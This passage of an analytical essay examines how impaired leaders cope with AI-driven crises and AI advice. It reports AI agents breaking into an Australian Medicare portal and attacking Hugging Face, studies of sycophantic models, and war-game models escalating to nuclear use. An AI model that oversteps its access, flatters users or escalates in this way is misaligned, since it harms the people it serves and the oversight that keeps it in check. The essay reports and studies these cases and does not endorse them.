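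Technical staff and officials seem to have made most of the decisions about PHP. A head of government would have had more to do if the attacks had cut off hospitals or benefit payments, or if ministers had wanted to accuse a foreign state.

### Months: the break-in at Medicare

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent, which lacked the usual public safeguards, had been researching medical spending. It turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.

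OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email and three months after the break-in.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September after phoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, a month later than the released documents do. The government said the agent had obtained no personal information,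 but Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might have got into three other government systems.

Albanese's situation was hardly an AI crisis by the strict definition. He had to decide when to tell the public, how hard to press Altman and what kind of inquiry to order, but he didn't have to do any of this on a particular day. He was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, 14 hours behind Canberra, so he may have been short of sleep, but he could have put off the call if he had felt unwell.

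Yet a slow event can gain a deadline when someone is about to reveal it. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Nolan (2026) describes in Fortune how OpenAI also kept quiet about a group of its agents that had taken over a German wiki, and confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. In a more serious case, a prime minister might learn of a break-in from a journalist at nine in the evening and have to respond by ten.

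### No time to wait out a bad spell

Waiting is the simplest protection against impairment, and leaders and their aides have often relied on it. Eden's infection came and went, so a decision he put off from a feverish Saturday to the following Wednesday might have been better. Nixon's aides postponed Heath's call until the morning. Someone with ten minutes to decide cannot wait, and the legal ways of transferring power are also too slow.

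A longer crisis gives a leader more time to wait for an impairment to pass, but it also has more days on which the leader could be impaired. Suppose a leader is impaired on one day in ten, perhaps because of migraines or poor sleep. A one-day crisis has a 10% chance of falling on a bad day. If the days are independent, a ten-day crisis has about a 65% chance of including at least one bad day (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

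Impaired days usually come in runs, since an infection may last a week and a depression for months. The table compares three leaders who are each impaired about 10% of the time. For the second, an impaired day is followed by another 80% of the time, so spells last five days on average. The third has one 36-day illness a year.

| Pattern of bad days | At least one in a ten-day crisis | Average number, if there are any | All ten days bad |
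|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 1.5 | Almost never |
| Five-day spells, on average | 26% | 3.8 | 1% |
| One 36-day illness a year | 12% | 8 | 7% |

When bad days cluster, the leader is more likely to get through the whole crisis unimpaired, but any bad spell takes up much more of it. Scattered bad days are the greater risk if the leader has to make an irreversible choice every day, because a single bad day may be enough to do the damage. If there is only one big choice and it can wait, the leader needs just one good day. Waiting then almost removes the risk for the first leader but cuts it only from 10% to 7% for the third.

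These figures are optimistic because they leave out the chance that the crisis makes the leader worse. Suppose the chance of a bad day starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points a day as the leader tires, with the days otherwise independent. The chance of at least one bad day in ten is then 88%, and the average number of bad days is 1.9 instead of 1. All the rates are invented, because nobody knows how often real leaders are impaired.

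### Lost sleep

AI agents can work all night, so the people responding to them may have to as well. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attacks exploit no new weaknesses. This suggests that governments should expect frequent alarms more than a single unstoppable attack, and even false alarms can interrupt a leader's sleep.

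Time zones add to the problem, because an urgent warning from a company on the other side of the world would often arrive at night. The Medicare break-in happened before dawn in Australia, and OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. Nobody noticed either one, so neither disrupted anyone's sleep.

The PHP emergency lasted 11 days, from the first attempted attacks to the report of 24 compromised firewalls. That is nearly as long as Van Dongen's experiment on short nights, in which volunteers didn't realise how badly they were doing. There is no evidence about how any head of government slept that October. The comparison suggests only that an AI crisis could easily last long enough for lost sleep to build up, and that the leader might not notice its effects.

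### Doubt about who or what is acting

In October 1962 Kennedy knew that the missiles were Soviet and that Khrushchev could remove them. A leader facing an AI-driven attack may not know whether the cause is a foreign government, a criminal gang, a company's runaway agent or an ordinary fault. On 20 October 2026, the day before the PHP fixes, a power problem at Google's data centres in London disrupted banks including Lloyds and HSBC, according to Dowling's newsletter. If it had happened a day or two later, some ministers might well have mistaken it for an attack.

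Even the company that runs an AI agent may not know what the agent is doing. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A president who called the company during such an attack could have been told, sincerely but wrongly, that its agents weren't responsible.

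A leader who doesn't know who or what is behind an AI attack has to keep several explanations in mind, each calling for a different response. Threatening retaliation may deter a government but is useless against a program that nobody controls. Acute stress makes it harder to keep several explanations in mind, so a stressed leader seems likely to settle on one culprit too early, though no experiment has tested this with an AI attack.

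### No rehearsed response

Falling back on practised responses did little harm during the PHP emergency, because organisations already knew how to take a website offline and install a fix, and many did so within hours. No such routine existed for the Medicare case. OpenAI used an address meant for members of the public, and Albanese had to ask an inquiry whether anyone could be prosecuted for what the agent did.

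Experience may not help a leader much in an AI crisis. *The Influence of Psychological Factors* contrasts weather forecasters, who make frequent predictions and soon find out if they were wrong, with leaders in nuclear crises or wars fought with untested technology, who get very little feedback. It predicts that overconfidence will be common in such conditions. A head of government who has never dealt with an AI crisis might treat it as a more familiar one, such as an attack by a hostile state, and follow the plan for that. Illness or exhaustion could make the mistake harder to correct, but this too is an inference.

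### What officials have done in exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes a game in which players acted as senior US national-security officials after a major AI-driven cyberattack. The players had trouble choosing a response without knowing who or what was behind the attack. This suggests that uncertainty about the attacker is a serious obstacle even for players who are well and in no danger.

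In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises in which officials and companies talked through security incidents involving AI. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, draws on the results and sets out how companies can share information about such incidents with the government. It deals with the kind of problem that later delayed the news about Medicare, though in a different country and far below the level of head of government.

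A third set of games covers years of imagined history. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions in which players led governments and AI companies. Races to build stronger systems repeatedly made the imagined world less stable. These are facilitators' observations, and they concern rivalry much more than how a leader acts during a single night of crisis.

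None of these exercises was designed to measure impairment. An organiser could do so fairly cheaply by running the same scenario with two groups of former ministers, one rested and one woken at three in the morning after little sleep. If the tired group blamed the wrong culprit more often, or kept to an early theory for longer, that result would be the first direct evidence for much of this argument.

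### Why speed may matter less than it seems

Heads of government rarely decide at machine speed. The fastest simulated attack took over five hours, and most of the first responses to a real one would be technical jobs that don't need a president's permission. In 2026, slow responses were often the bigger problem. Even a healthy prime minister couldn't have made up for the months the PHP developers put off a fix, or the almost one month OpenAI took to send an email about something it had already recorded.

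The PHP emergency also did less damage than many people feared. Whittaker says the world largely averted a wave of mass hacking, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Even a minister who shut down a website in a panic could usually restore it the next morning.

Planning also lets leaders make hard choices before a crisis, when they are calmer. A rested prime minister could decide in March which officials may disconnect a hospital network without asking, which events justify waking her, and how much evidence she would want before accusing another country. Her colleagues would have weeks to argue with her, and she could sleep through the first night of a crisis in October while others followed the plan. But a plan can also leave leaders with too few options, as the railway timetables of 1914 did, and a plan for an AI crisis would rest on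 guesses because nobody has been through one.

There are good reasons not to worry about speed in most cyberattacks and in break-ins discovered late, where confusion and the length of the crisis are more likely to wear a leader down. Those reasons are much weaker for missile warnings. Officials can decide in advance how to check an alarm and whom to call, but a US president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, still has to decide whether to do so, possibly within minutes of waking up.

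## What AI advice does for a tired, ill or frightened leader

A leader woken at night by a crisis could ask an AI system what to do. Good advice might make up for some of the judgment lost to stress and lack of sleep, while bad advice could leave the leader wrong and more confident than before. In experiments, people often follow wrong AI advice. But few experiments have tested people who are tired, ill or afraid, and the two below that put participants under strain did not find that it made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

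### From a confident answer to a confident mistake

Suppose a prime minister who has slept for three hours asks a chatbot whether a neighbour's troop movements mean an invasion is coming. The chatbot answers fluently and confidently that they do, but it is wrong. She would normally ask for the original reports, but tonight she doesn't. The answer matches what she already feared, so she becomes more certain of an invasion without any new evidence.

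Her failure to check is an example of automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation despite other available evidence that it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students, some with an automated aid, watch instruments in a simulated cockpit. When the aid missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, about 65% of its users took that action. The researchers didn't vary fatigue, stress or time pressure.

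In the main study of this effect with modern AI, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a pen and a notebook cost £11 together and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, the pen costs 50p, but many people say £1. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others.

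In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", because people seemed to adopt the answer without thinking the problem through.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%. Their accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points, because the chatbot was wrong roughly half the time. In the third experiment, people were just as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

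These figures can also be used to estimate how accurate an adviser must be to help. If the chatbot is right a fraction q of the time, its users will solve 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) per cent of the puzzles. This equals the 45.8% that people solved alone when q is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was right more often than that would have helped on average, even if most of its answers were wrong. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and several right answers wouldn't make up for a wrong one when a president is deciding whether to retaliate for a missile attack.

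### What happens under strain

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no time limit. Those with the limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the others, so hurrying didn't make them more trusting. But running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which could have hidden a small increase.

Time pressure cut people's accuracy on the puzzles from 46.9% to 32.6% when they worked alone. Regular chatbot users under time pressure still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot's advice was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. An impaired leader may therefore gain more from a good adviser than a healthy leader would, because the impaired leader's own judgment is worse. People chose whether to use the chatbot, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

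In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids in states of sleep loss* (2011), Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey had people run a simulated life-support system during the day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. Surprisingly, they checked the automated aid's advice more carefully at night and showed less automation bias. They did worse on a second task, though, so the extra checking seems to have taken attention away from it.

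The tired participants may have been careful because they knew they were tired. A leader who has slept six hours a night for two weeks, or has taken a stimulant, may feel fine and see no reason to check the AI's advice. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested people in that state. The experiments also didn't test the effects of fever, opioids, alcohol or the fear of a real attack.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a choice closer to national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The study didn't vary fatigue or stress,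 and its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

A leader may have little time to check a system's advice. In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both men on board. The system had wrongly classified the plane as a missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were specialists, but their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms.

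An AI system's confidence can also affect its user's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after they no longer had the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a reason to be accurate. This could matter a great deal in a crisis, when the best decision is often to wait for better information.

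But people sometimes resist confident AI judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw an AI system's verdict on whether a speaker was lying diverged further from its accusations as its confidence rose. This may be partly because a more extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. Still, a leader who trusts a foreign counterpart might dismiss a correct warning that the counterpart is lying.

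Motivation and quick feedback also help. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it, participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without the payment and feedback. Leaders have plenty of motivation, but in a crisis they rarely find out within seconds whether they were right.

### Persuasion and flattery

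AI systems can change people's minds even when those people haven't asked for advice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

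Slow, hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. If leaders respond the same way, one long conversation on the night of a crisis is a greater risk than months of routine use. None of these experiments tested leaders, who have advisers to argue the other side.

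A chatbot may also tell leaders what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five assistants often changed correct answers when a user doubted them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 later models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. After discussing a quarrel with a flattering model, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted that model more.

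Experiments have had conflicting results on whether a chatbot's agreement makes political views firmer. Steve Rathje and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that it does. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot that tried to reinforce people's views did not make them firmer, while one that argued against those views made people less confident for up to 21 days. So the third step in the prime minister's mistake, in which agreement makes her surer, is plausible but not certain.

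Leaders could get flattering advice long before chatbots existed. Macmillan's assurance that Eisenhower would not stand in the way gave Eden a reason to ignore his ambassador's warnings. Chatbots add a new danger because a leader can consult one at three in the morning, when nobody else is there to object.

### Language models in simulated crises

A flattering AI adviser would do less damage if its own tendencies were cautious. Researchers have tested whether they are by having language models play governments in invented crises. The main studies are *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues; the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues; and Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

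| Study | Models and release dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 (2022–2023) | All sometimes escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons |
| Jensen and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Some recommended force much more readily than others, and advice varied with the country involved |
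| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of 21 games |

In Payne's games, no model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline. If current models do the same, a short decision time could push both the leader and the AI system toward escalation.

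These results are weak evidence about the advice a leader would get at the end of 2026, because all three companies have released newer models since. The models also played the leader, and playing a ruthless president in a game is different from advising a real one. People also take risks in war games that they might not take in real life, and Payne had no human players to compare the models with.

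*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with AI models from 2022 to 2024 in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices were fairly similar to the experts', but the discussions the models wrote contained too little disagreement. Telling a model that its players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference. A leader who reads an AI-simulated debate may therefore think that several advisers agree, when one system wrote all the parts.

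### Restoring options and keeping a record

AI could also help with the abilities that stress and sleep loss seem to weaken most. Someone under stress struggles to keep several options in mind, so a system could store every option from the first meeting and, before the final decision, show any that are no longer being discussed. An official with a notebook could do this too, but may be afraid to raise an idea the leader has already rejected. Eden sidelined people who did.

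In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some of their 199 participants commit to an answer, wait, or ask for help before seeing an AI system's advice. These participants relied less on wrong advice than those who got the advice immediately with an explanation. They also liked the system less, so an exhausted leader might demand immediate advice. Staff could insist that the leader write down a view before anyone opens the chatbot.

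AI summaries could help leaders in a future crisis handle a flood of messages like the one in 1914, but they could also leave out the doubts in those messages. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. The worst models made claims broader than the original in 26% to 73% of cases, and AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. In a crisis, the same error could turn "the fleet may be preparing to sail" into "the fleet is preparing to sail". Newer models may make this error less often, but a leader should still see the original wording of any report that could lead to war.

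A system that records a leader's reasons would let them check in the morning whether those reasons still make sense. A deputy who takes over could also see what the leader knew and when, and historians would have the kind of evidence they lack about Eden. Leaders have good reason to refuse such a system, though, since Nixon's recordings helped to end his presidency.

### Listening for signs of decline

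In *Tracking Discourse Complexity Preceding Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2015), Visar Berisha and colleagues tested whether changes in speech could reveal a leader's illness. They compared transcripts of 46 press conferences by Ronald Reagan, who announced in 1994 that he had Alzheimer's disease, with 101 by his successor, George H. W. Bush. Over his eight years in office, Reagan came to use fewer different words and more fillers and vague nouns such as "thing", while Bush showed no such trend.

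The study is suggestive, but it compares only two men, and the researchers already knew which of them had developed the disease. Reagan was also older than Bush and was in office twice as long. A smaller vocabulary doesn't show that his judgment had declined.

In a larger study, *Linguistic markers predict onset of Alzheimer's disease* (2020), Elif Eyigoz and colleagues used people's written descriptions of a picture to predict who would develop Alzheimer's, on average more than seven years before diagnosis. Their program was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the group later developed the disease.

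Short-term impairment may be easier to detect if software can compare a person's voice with how they normally sound. In *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features* (2023), Brian Suffoletto and colleagues recorded 18 adults reading tongue twisters before and after drinking, and their software identified intoxication with 98% accuracy. Such a test might have given Kissinger better evidence than his impression that Nixon sounded "loaded". But the study was small and took place in a laboratory, and a president would have to agree to be tested.

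Frequent testing makes even a low error rate a problem. If software wrongly flags a healthy leader 5% of the time and runs once a week, it will raise about ten false alarms in a four-year term. Each would be easy to leak. A cold, a new speechwriter or an election campaign can also change how a leader talks, which could trigger a false alarm.

Because speeches are public, opponents could run many tests on a leader's speeches without permission and publish only the worst result. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office, and 1,189 of them answered no. Most had never met him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won, and the American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to diagnose public figures they hadn't examined. Software could make the same abuse easier and make the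 results look more precise than they are.

The safest use is probably private. A leader could let a doctor compare the leader's speech this week with earlier speech and treat a change as a reason for an examination. A medical panel could also use the results as a reason for an examination, but not as a diagnosis.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In all these uses, the leader still makes the decision. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person.

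Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that according to her sources, some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will hand over authority to AI systems and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to use it that way becomes irrational or even unethical, just as people should drive less once automated cars are safer. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

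Rival executives think people should keep control of their future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take control a "silent consensus". In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), saying that the views were his own.

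Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He has mixed views on letting AI do such tasks and would accept some limits, including on AI that builds more powerful AI. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

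Dario Amodei's denial didn't satisfy his critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people. But Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the executives' stated positions are closer than they appear in this argument.

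Human impairment strengthens the case for handing some decisions to AI. An AI system should sometimes be compared with a president who has just woken up or has been drinking, and it doesn't have to be very good to make better decisions than that president. Drunk driving is part of the case for automated cars for the same reason.

Opponents of giving power to an AI can reply that most impairment passes and that a healthy deputy can take over. An impaired leader is also a poor judge of when to delegate, and might hand over too much and be unable to take it back. Voters also choose leaders partly for reasons other than competence. A feverish president has the same legal authority as a healthy one, and if the president becomes incapacitated, that authority passes to another person whom voters or their representatives chose.

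Amodei's distinction doesn't settle the hardest case, ordering a nuclear strike, which is about as "safety-critical" as a decision can be but is also an act of government. One option between the two positions is to let an AI system slow a decision but not make one. For instance, it could automatically call a second official when a leader who has been awake for 24 hours tries to order an attack. Even this would give the system some power over the leader, and a false alarm during a real attack could use up critical minutes.
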